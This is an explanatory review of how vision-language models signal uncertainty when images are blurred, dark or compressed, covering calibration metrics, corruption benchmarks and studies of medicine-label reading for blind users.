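# How multimodal AI models report uncertainty when images are degraded in safety-critical use

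## How can a model report uncertainty about an image?

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. People use such models to interpret medical scans, road scenes, industrial equipment and the labels of household products, often from images that are blurred, dark, washed out or heavily compressed. These losses of quality, called degradations, make a wrong answer more likely. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, users need a warning when the answer has become unreliable. The warning may be a phrase in the answer, a number, a refusal, or a quantity that software reads from inside the model.

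A blind person might photograph a medicine bottle in a dim kitchen and ask an assistant app what the label says. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools in the United States, and 39 said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. Such photographs are often poor. In *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users*, Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019) examined 265 pictures of medicine packages that visually impaired people had sent to the VizWiz app. They found that 46% were legible and only 6% contained complete information.

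The assistant could name a drug and dose without reservation, name them but warn that the label is too dark to be sure, ask for a new photograph, or decline to read the label. A misreading is hardest for the user to catch when the assistant states it confidently. One respondent told Garg and colleagues that an AI tool had given "completely different names of medicines than what is printed on the packet". *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a prescription app that misread a handwritten line for "Napa" syrup as morphine and issued three false warnings about drug interactions.

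Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) ranks a fabricated medicine as the worst error a phone-based reader can make, followed by a wrong dosing detail. An omission ranks well below both because the user still has the paper prescription. Jayaraman calls this ranking a design choice, not a clinical finding. It suits sighted users better than blind users, who may have no other way to read the prescription when the app declines.

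### From photograph to text

Most current models have three parts, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, set out formally. A vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector then maps these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words, and the results are called visual tokens. The language model receives them together with the question and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the notation of *LRCP* (2026), the probability of a whole answer Y is

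$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, Y_{1:j-1})$$

where $F^v$ stands for the visual tokens, $F^t$ for the tokens of the question, and $y_j$ for the j-th of the L tokens in the answer. This is the probability of a string of words given the picture and the question. It is not the probability that the label really carries those words, and much of the difficulty with confidence signals comes from that gap.

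A photo can lose detail both when it is taken and when it is compressed. In a dim kitchen, the camera sensor collects little light, so random noise hides the faint contrast between print and paper, and an unsteady hand blurs what remains. Compression removes more detail. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read and that repeated compression is worse.

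The provider's software may then shrink the picture. Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels and limit the number per image. A photograph of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 by 1449 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1456 by 819 for the rest, which leaves about one pixel in seven. In an example from Anthropic, even a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels shrinks to 924 by 1307 on the models with the lower limit. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Its GPT-6 Astra model normally keeps a picture at its original size, but its "high" detail setting shrinks a 2048-pixel square to 1600 pixels a side. Small print that is legible on the phone's screen may therefore be illegible in the copy the model receives, which the user never sees.

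Images also lose detail inside the model. Of the three open models that Li and colleagues examined, two compress the image in the connector. Qwen2.5-VL merges 576 patches into 144 tokens, and Idefics2 reduces them to 64. The third, LLaVA, keeps all 576 but still loses detail. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about a blind user's photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered "18". Several of the patches containing the answer were among those that Li and colleagues reconstructed least accurately from the connector's output.

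More recent models have the same problem. *ResVision* (2026) measured how well fine patterns survive encoding in Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next. At eight light-dark cycles across the width of one token, the final visual tokens retained 0.447 of the pattern's strength, against 0.995 for an even surface. The AllSpark team, which ran the study, also found that the language model failed to use some of the detail that survived encoding. They placed between 6 and 20 objects across ten token positions, and a simple classifier trained on the visual tokens recovered every count. Given the same images, the language model was right at least 93% of the time when there was less than one object per token and 27% of the time at one per token. It was never right when there was more than one per token.

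Enlarging an image can help with these internal losses, but it cannot restore detail the sensor missed. The number of visual tokens does not indicate image quality, because it depends on the image's dimensions. A nearly black photograph produces as many tokens as a sharp one of the same size, and the language model can write a fluent answer from either.

### Four signals of doubt

Stated confidence is the confidence a model gives in its answer, in words or as a number such as "90%". Users can ask any model for it, and generating it takes little extra computation. But because it is generated text, a model can learn that people often write "90%" without learning when 90% is correct. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) offers some evidence of this problem. In the vision-language models it covers, stated confidence changed little when the researchers replaced or removed the reasoning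 behind the answer. Some models rarely give a usable number. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) obtained one from SmolVLM in only one of five pilot attempts.

Token probability comes from inside the model. Ferdous averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the T tokens of its answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

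where x is the picture and question together. The calculation needs no second run, but it does need access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold. It also mixes doubt about the picture with doubt about wording: a model that hesitates between "tablet" and "pill" loses probability without being any less sure of the drug. A related measure, token entropy, captures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Another method, P(true), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of "true".

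Agreement among repeated answers requires no such access. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and compares the replies. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning, so that "metformin, 500 mg" and "500 mg of metformin" count as one, and then computes

$$SE = -\sum_{k} p(C_k)\,\log p(C_k)$$

where $p(C_k)$ is the share of replies in group k. Seven readings of "metformin" and three of "metoprolol" give an entropy of 0.61, while ten identical readings give 0. Ten identical wrong readings also give 0. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, found that short answers often fall into a single group even when the randomness is high, and the name of a drug is a short answer.

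A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that the image does not allow an answer. Users are unlikely to miss an abstention, but it is binary and can depend heavily on the instructions. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to sort noisy photographs into ten classes. Adding an instruction to return "unknown" for ambiguous pictures made the remaining answers much more accurate. A system can also use any numerical score to decide when to abstain by setting a threshold, which determines its coverage (the share of questions answered) and its risk (the error rate among those answers).

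Researchers disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites some studies of language models that favour stated confidence and others that favour token probability or agreement. It shows that the way of measuring can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are identical.

### Missing information and missing knowledge

A model may misread a medicine label because the letters are not legible in the photograph, or because the model does not know the drug. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *FUSE* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty in vision-language models to ambiguity or noise in the input, and epistemic uncertainty to weak knowledge or to inputs unlike the training data. Better light may make a dark label readable, but a drug the model has never encountered calls for a pharmacist even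 when the photograph is sharp.

A model needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise that a picture of it lacks information. Wang and Nalisnick had models write 20 captions for each image and measured how much the captions differed. As they added noise to everyday photographs, the captions varied more, and the models declined to classify the images with the most varied captions. But in photographs of galaxies whose shapes human volunteers disagreed about, the models' captions varied no more than they did for clear galaxies, and letting the models answer "unknown" helped only marginally. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models knew too little about galaxies to notice the ambiguity. A model without the relevant expertise might similarly fail to notice that a poor X-ray is missing information.

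Some researchers consider the two-way division too coarse. Noise in a photograph, for instance, counts as irreducible uncertainty only until someone takes another photograph. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the uncertainty comes from the image, the question, or both together, because the answer determines whether the user should retake the picture, rephrase the question or defer to someone else. They tested whether existing scores could separate problematic items from clean ones in photographs by blind users. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one such score, semantic entropy, did this about equally well for faulty images and faulty questions (0.85 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance). A high score was therefore a fair sign of a problem, but users could not tell from it what to change.

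### Measuring a confidence signal

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into B groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

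$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert acc_b - conf_b \rvert$$

The Brier score works on single answers. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer i, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is

$$Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

For both measures, lower is better. Error-detection AUROC asks a different question: how often does a randomly chosen right answer have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one? Ties count as half:

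$$AUROC = P(c_{right} > c_{wrong}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{right} = c_{wrong})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every picture and is right on 90 of 100. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0, and its Brier score of 0.09 also looks good. But right and wrong answers get the same stated confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the user cannot tell which ten answers to distrust. If poor light then cuts accuracy to 22% and the model still states 90%, the ECE rises to 0.68 and the Brier score to 0.63. The ECE was 0 earlier only because the pictures were easy enough for the model to get 90% of them right. Ferdous measured nearly the same case in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small 2024 model. In severe low light, it stated 87% confidence on average but was right only 22% of the time, which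 gave an ECE of 0.65.

Conversely, a model that states 60% on each of its 90 right answers and 40% on each of its 10 wrong ones has an ECE of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.16, both worse than those of a model that always states 90%. But its AUROC is a perfect 1. Simple rescaling could correct its stated confidence, but could not make a constant 90% distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is therefore more useful for deciding when to defer to a person, provided there are enough errors to rank. On clean images, Ferdous reports an AUROC of 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability, but the model was right on 99 of 100 images, so both figures depend on where a single wrong answer falls in the ranking.

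Seifi and colleagues provide a broader comparison, on twelve open models and five sets of questions. The pictures were ordinary ones, not deliberately degraded.

| Signal | Version tested by Seifi and colleagues | Computing cost (one answer = 1) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Number given with the answer | 1 | 0.60 |
| Token-level signal | Highest token entropy, from the answer itself | 1 | 0.60 |
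| Token-level signal | Highest token entropy, from a second and more random run | 2 | 0.67 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | P(true) | 2 | 0.71 |
| Agreement among answers | Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.71 |
| Abstention | "UNKNOWN" when uncertain | 1 | 0.60 |

The best single method in the study, a refinement of semantic entropy, reached 0.74, meaning that even with good pictures it ranked a wrong answer above a right one in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

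### What an appropriate report would contain

For the dark medicine label, a good reply would begin by naming the defect. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) includes a sample reply that describes an image as "quite blurry" and the contents of a jar as therefore hard to identify with certainty. Only six of the 86 people surveyed by Garg and colleagues felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a rejected photograph was not good enough. Users also need to know how to correct the problem. One respondent wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Advice to turn on a lamp and hold the bottle closer is more useful than a notice that the image quality is low.

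The model's stated confidence should also fall by as much as the damage lowers its accuracy. The best model that Garg and colleagues tested identified 98% of products in good photographs, 75% in poor ones, and 69% in photographs with several defects. If a model with that accuracy lowered its stated confidence only from 98% to 95% for photographs with several defects, it would still be overconfident by 26 points.

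Finally, the user needs the time and means to act on the warning. Jayaraman's prescription reader rejects a photograph when its text-recognition confidence is below 0.87 and asks for another before suggesting any medicine. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes assistive systems that bring in a human agent when the model is unsure or the stakes are high. If the second photograph is no better than the first, the user still needs someone to ask, such as a sighted volunteer or the pharmacy, before the next dose is due.

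## How are degraded images tested?

Researchers mostly test models with corruption benchmarks, which are sets of images degraded on purpose. They take clean pictures with known answers, use software to damage copies in fixed ways, and ask the model the same questions again. Since only the picture has changed, any new mistake comes from the damage.

Most such benchmarks derive from ImageNet-C, which was built to test image classifiers, the older systems that sort photographs into fixed categories. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The corruptions belong to four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. For example, Gaussian noise imitates a sensor in poor light, and motion blur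 imitates a moving camera. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's errors E on corruption c, added up over the severities s, by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

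$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later classifier, scored 77%. On clean pictures it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost much of its advantage on damaged ones. A second version of the score subtracts each model's clean error first, and by that measure Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

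These scores measure only whether the label is right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used the same kind of corruptions to test whether a classifier's confidence stays trustworthy. As the damage grew, accuracy fell and calibration worsened. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen using clean held-out pictures. It kept calibration error low under mild damage, but the error rose steeply as the damage became heavy. Temperature scaling may therefore fail on the pictures for which users most need a warning. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

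### Three corruptions in formulas

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, so a corruption is a calculation on that grid. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$I'(x,y)=\sum_{u,v} G_\sigma(u,v)\,I(x-u,\,y-v),\qquad G_\sigma(u,v)\propto e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

The blur width $\sigma$ is measured in pixels, so the same value may badly degrade a thumbnail but have no visible effect on a full-size photograph. Printed strokes much thinner than $\sigma$ fade into the paper.

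Low light takes two steps. To dim pictures of indoor rooms, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, undo the brightness curve that cameras apply to stored pixels, reduce the light, and apply the curve again. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, this gives

$$x' = \left(2^{-\Delta EV}\, x^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2}$$

Each unit of $\Delta EV$ halves the light. At the darkest level, 9 units, the scene keeps 1/512 of its light, and a white pixel drops from 255 to 15 on the usual 0–255 scale.

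The second step adds noise. A sensor counts electrons released by light, and the count N varies by chance around its expected value $\lambda$. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, use a standard model of the recorded value y:

$$N \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda), \qquad y = gN + b + \epsilon$$

Here g is the camera's gain, b is a fixed offset and $\epsilon$ is noise from the electronics. N varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 electrons and 10% at 100. A picture that has only been dimmed in software is therefore much less noisy than a real night photograph. Ferdous used a simpler method, multiplying brightness by as little as 0.15 and adding Gaussian noise.

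JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients F, which run from broad shading to fine detail. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size Q:

$$\hat F(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

Any coefficient smaller than half its quantization step becomes zero. Lower quality settings use larger steps. The steps are usually largest for fine detail, so thin strokes degrade early.

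### What hurts vision-language models most

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind on recent open models. It uses 49 types of alteration. Forty-two have three levels of severity and seven are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, which makes 133 settings. The paper tests 11 models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and bases its main comparison on nine of them.

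The questions came from two multiple-choice sets: 869 from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional knowledge with up to ten options per question. Saxena and colleagues also asked every question with no picture at all. The difference between accuracy with a clean picture and accuracy without one is the visual gain, and they express damage as a share of it:

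$$RCE = \frac{Acc_{clean} - Acc_{damaged}}{Acc_{clean} - Acc_{no\ image}}$$

At 100%, a damaged image is no more useful than no image. Average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The table shows the accuracy lost on MMBench, in percentage points, at low, middle and high severity.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement with interpolation | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
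| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Shot noise (the random electron count) | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Glass blur (as through frosted glass) | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Enlargement at high severity removed 66% of the average visual gain on MMBench, while JPEG compression had almost no effect. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at their highest severity. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points. Some of that loss may come from the scoring, because the answer key stays the same when the image changes. A model that correctly describes an inverted red car as cyan gets no credit.

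### Why a worse-looking picture can be easier

Glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high severity in all four families. More generally, Saxena and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall steadily with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Those rates probably overstate the problem, because they include reversals of a single question, which is worth less than 0.2 points. The glass blur result is too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

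Part of the explanation is that severity labels are not comparable across corruptions or studies. Saxena and colleagues ordered the levels within each corruption by eye, so "high" fog and "high" compression need not be equally severe. The most severe JPEG setting in VLM-RobustBench is quality 20, while Ferdous used 30, 15 and 7, which may be one reason compression looks so harmless in the table. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where benchmarks define, group and scale their degradations differently.

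The kind of damage also matters. Dimming changes all the pixels together and leaves edges in place, while elastic distortion moves them. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that displaced or interpolated detail no longer matches the patch patterns that vision encoders learned in training.

People are also poor judges of what software can extract from a dark picture. Park and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, open-ended questions about dimmed indoor scenes. With the light reduced by 7.5 units, GPT-4o's score fell from 75% to 67%, and the human score fell from 85% to 51%. GPT-4o may have picked up differences too faint for people to see on a screen, or relied on what rooms usually contain, but the scores don't show which.

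Finally, the damage may not affect the detail needed to answer the question. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), blur cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at recognising fonts by 17 points, but models still named colours correctly more than 90% of the time under severe damage. Mild JPEG compression even raised GPT-5.2's font score from 54% to 62%.

### Questions that barely need the picture

Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with clean pictures and about 24% with no pictures, compared with roughly 10% for random guessing. Damaging the pictures raised its score in 74% of the settings. A benchmark with questions that a model can answer without the picture can make the model look robust when it hardly uses the picture.

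The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. In *CLEAR* (2026), every commercial and open model lost substantial accuracy on damaged versions of six standard benchmarks. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model, scored 38.5% on the clean images of MMMU, the benchmark MMMU-Pro is based on, and 37.0% under motion blur. Fog left all six subject scores unchanged to the last digit for both Phi-3-Vision and a newer Phi model, so the fog may have been negligible or never reached the models.

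Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove questions of this kind. They began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and tested three small models on each, with 19 corruptions at five severities. They dropped the 2,250 questions on which at least one model never changed its answer as severity rose, and kept 849 of the rest. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but error rates on the remaining questions can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

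Even when a multiple-choice question requires the picture, a model can guess the right answer. Random choice would score 33% on Park and colleagues' questions, so the 30–35% that some models scored on the darkest pictures is no evidence of visual understanding. Some models scored lower than GPT-4 did with the text alone.

### Simulated damage and real photographs

When researchers simulate damage, they can compare each degraded image with its clean original. Photographs that were degraded when taken, such as blind users' blurred photographs in VizWiz, have no sharp copy to compare with. But simulated damage may be unrealistic, because most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, while real photographs often combine blur, noise and compression.

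In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones, using segmentation models, which label every pixel of a road scene. They compared scores on corrupted clear-weather pictures with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation across models was 0.76, and they concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. The correlation was higher for snow (0.87) but much lower for fog (0.35) and for altered brightness compared with real night (0.27). Simulated scores therefore poorly predicted real ones for two of the conditions that matter most in driving. Even a high correlation would show only that the same models do well on both kinds of image, not that their scores fall by the same amount.

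More recent work on vision-language models also gives mixed results. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which uses degraded driving videos, Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four simulated conditions but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the corresponding real ones. Choosing between them for a vehicle by simulated scores would have meant picking the wrong model. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models did better on both kinds of video. *RealityBench* (2026) compares 22 models on synthetic and real pictures of physical work, such as reading a tape measure. The rank correlations between the two kinds of picture were 0.63 to 0.79, even though the synthetic pictures were of acceptable quality.

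Simulated dark images resemble real ones more closely when the simulation includes realistic noise. Park and colleagues darkened indoor photographs and compared the results with real dark photographs of the same scenes. With dimming alone, the mismatch in noise was 14.8 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Their full noise model reduced it to 3.3. Pais and colleagues made a similar comparison using a pedestrian detector, a narrower system than a vision-language model. On several measures, the detector's scores on real and simulated dark images were statistically indistinguishable, but only when the simulation included realistic noise.

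Simulation can test conditions that are rare in real photographs. In the real photographs Pais and colleagues used, darkness didn't seem to affect the detector, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people were in very deep shadow. When the researchers darkened well-lit people without raising the camera's gain, the detection score fell from 30% to 10% or less, and below 3.5 electrons per pixel the detector found nobody.

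The simulated scans in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a study of document question answering, were too easy. A vision-language model scored 0.76 on artificially damaged pages, compared with 0.83 for the original digital files. It did worse on the real test, where the scans were dirtier and the documents longer.

One compromise is to photograph known originals under bad conditions. *RobustVisRAG* (2026) printed documents and photographed them with blur, low light, low resolution, shadow and damaged paper. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) used a real camera to take 202,000 pictures of 2,000 originals under varied lighting and camera settings. Both approaches use a real sensor and keep a clean original for comparison, but the degradation is still staged.

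### What accuracy leaves out

Most of these benchmarks record whether the answer was right and nothing about the model's confidence. Sui and colleagues are an exception. For 13 open models they read the probability assigned to each option and measured the distance between the top option's probability and the outcome:

$$C = \lvert\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer right}\} - p_{top} \,\rvert$$

In 12% of Sui and colleagues' comparisons, corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, and C rose by an average of 0.68 in those cases. C equals $1 - p_{top}$ for a right answer and $p_{top}$ for a wrong one, where $p_{top}$ is the probability of the model's answer. Because C cannot be negative, the new wrong answers had an average probability of at least 68%. They caution that these probabilities are not calibrated, but a system that deferred to a person only when the probability was below 50% would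 have missed many of these errors.

Tests usually don't let the model decline to answer. Saxena and colleagues told the models to reply "with only the letter of the correct option", and Park and colleagues required exactly one of the listed answers. A reply that the picture is too dark to judge therefore scores the same as a wrong guess.

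## Does stated confidence fall as images get worse?

In most experiments, stated confidence falls much less than accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from commercial models released in 2023 and 2024 and from small open models. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that some current commercial models do better.

### Three early commercial models

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 everyday questions about images, 29 deliberately tricky questions about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting tasks. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression to the images at five severities. The models had to give a confidence percentage with each answer to the everyday and tricky questions. The researchers used few images because they had to check more than 3,700 replies by hand, since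 a correct open-ended answer can be worded in several ways.

On the everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every severity, and most confidence figures were between 80% and 100%. Calibration error (ECE) rose with severity for every model and every corruption, though only slightly for blur and compression. Claude 3 Opus did worst, on noisy images. The models made more errors on the tricky questions, and the pattern was clearer. A straight line through the severity levels explained 68–95% of the variation in ECE, versus 11–93% for the everyday questions. Each point on those lines rests on at most 36 answers, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its slope.

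In two examples, the model's confidence did not fall when its answer became wrong. GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. At the second level of noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence, and at the third level it gave the same wrong answer with 100% confidence. It did not say that the image was too noisy to judge until the fifth level, where it gave 30%. Claude 3 Opus correctly placed a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, and its confidence fell from 90% to 70% as the blur increased. When it switched its answer to Lake Como in Italy, its confidence rose to 75%.

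The models sometimes refused to answer questions about heavily degraded images, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left these refusals out of the calibration figures. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred images far more often than the other two models and also had the lowest ECE, which the researchers take as some evidence that refusing improves calibration. Part of this effect comes from excluding images that the model would probably have gotten wrong. That can't fully explain the differences in ECE, because the three models refused noisy everyday images at similar rates and still differed.

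For the counting tasks, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. Most of the time, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it, even for undamaged images. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were too narrow. The models declined only 11 of 624 counting requests.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to the models' token probabilities, so they could not tell whether the models lacked information about their errors or only failed to state it. Ferdous could compare token probabilities with stated confidence because he used two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. He asked each model to identify the dish in 100 food photographs from a choice of four names. He tested the clean originals and six kinds of damage at three severities each, which gave 19 conditions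 and 3,800 predictions across the two models.

Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, because the model replied "90" almost every time. This was close to its actual accuracy in most conditions, since accuracy stayed at 87% or higher under every kind of damage except low light. However, its stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by error-detection AUROC. The table gives Qwen2-VL-2B's results, with approximate counts of wrong answers.

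| Damage | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 20° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Heavy motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking to 15% and enlarging again | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, 30% brightness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, 15% brightness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

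Ferdous concludes that the model has usable information about its own errors that it does not express. The table supports this for moderate damage, but the evidence is limited. He calls the difference between stated confidence and token probability statistically robust in four conditions because the confidence intervals do not overlap. Those conditions include clean images and the 20° rotation, where there was only one mistake to rank. Severe glare is a better test because it produced 13 mistakes, and there the intervals overlap slightly (0.55–0.83 for stated confidence and 0.80–0.98 for token probability).

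Severe low light is the only condition with many mistakes, and there token probability loses its advantage and neither signal would have given a useful warning. Accuracy fell by 77 points from its clean-image level, while stated confidence fell by 2.9 points and token probability by 5.7. The interval for token probability's AUROC, 0.48–0.75, includes chance (0.5). SmolVLM did no better. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its token probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 54% of the time.

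The study also covers only food pictures. Ferdous used one prompt for each model, so the constant 90% may partly reflect the prompt. The multiple-choice format gave the models no way to decline to answer.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) provides broader evidence that models can hold information that their answers don't reflect. It uses 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which one change, such as hiding an object, makes the outcome impossible to determine. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the two kinds of video apart with an AUROC of up to 0.91, yet the 16 models rarely abstained when they should have. However, the altered videos lacked the necessary evidence altogether, while a blurred or dark image usually retains some of it.

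### Why temperature scaling made the worst case worse

Developers can also apply temperature scaling, which worked poorly on heavily damaged pictures in Ovadia and colleagues' classifier tests, to stated confidence. With a constant T, a stated confidence c becomes

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. Ferdous fitted T on clean images and got 0.50, because Qwen2-VL-2B was underconfident on them, stating about 90% confidence while being right 99% of the time. With this T, the formula turns 90% into 98.8%, which is consistent with the drop he reports in clean-image ECE, from 0.090 to 0.002.

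The same correction raises a stated confidence of 87% to 97.8%. In severe low light, this made the model even more overconfident, and ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. A different T would not have solved the problem, because the model's stated confidence was nearly the same for clean and dark pictures. The system would need some other sign that a picture was dark to treat the two differently.

### Larger models and compressed models

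Developers often compress a model to fit on a phone or a cheap graphics card. The usual method, quantization, stores each of the model's internal numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) repeated the food test with three versions of Qwen2-VL that each fit on the same 16 GB card. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions.

| | 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 7 billion parameters, 4-bit |
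|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a usable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Compressing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but made its token probability a much weaker signal. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this. The larger model always gave a confidence number, but it was often uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.60 or lower in 8 of the 19 conditions and between 0.51 and 0.56 in low light.

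Ferdous also reports that the gap between the two signals widens as models grow, from 0.19 to 0.29, but that comparison uses only the two compressed models. The uncompressed small model had a gap of 0.39, so the apparent widening may have occurred because compression damaged the small model. A safer conclusion is that going from 2 to 7 billion parameters did not make stated confidence a good signal.

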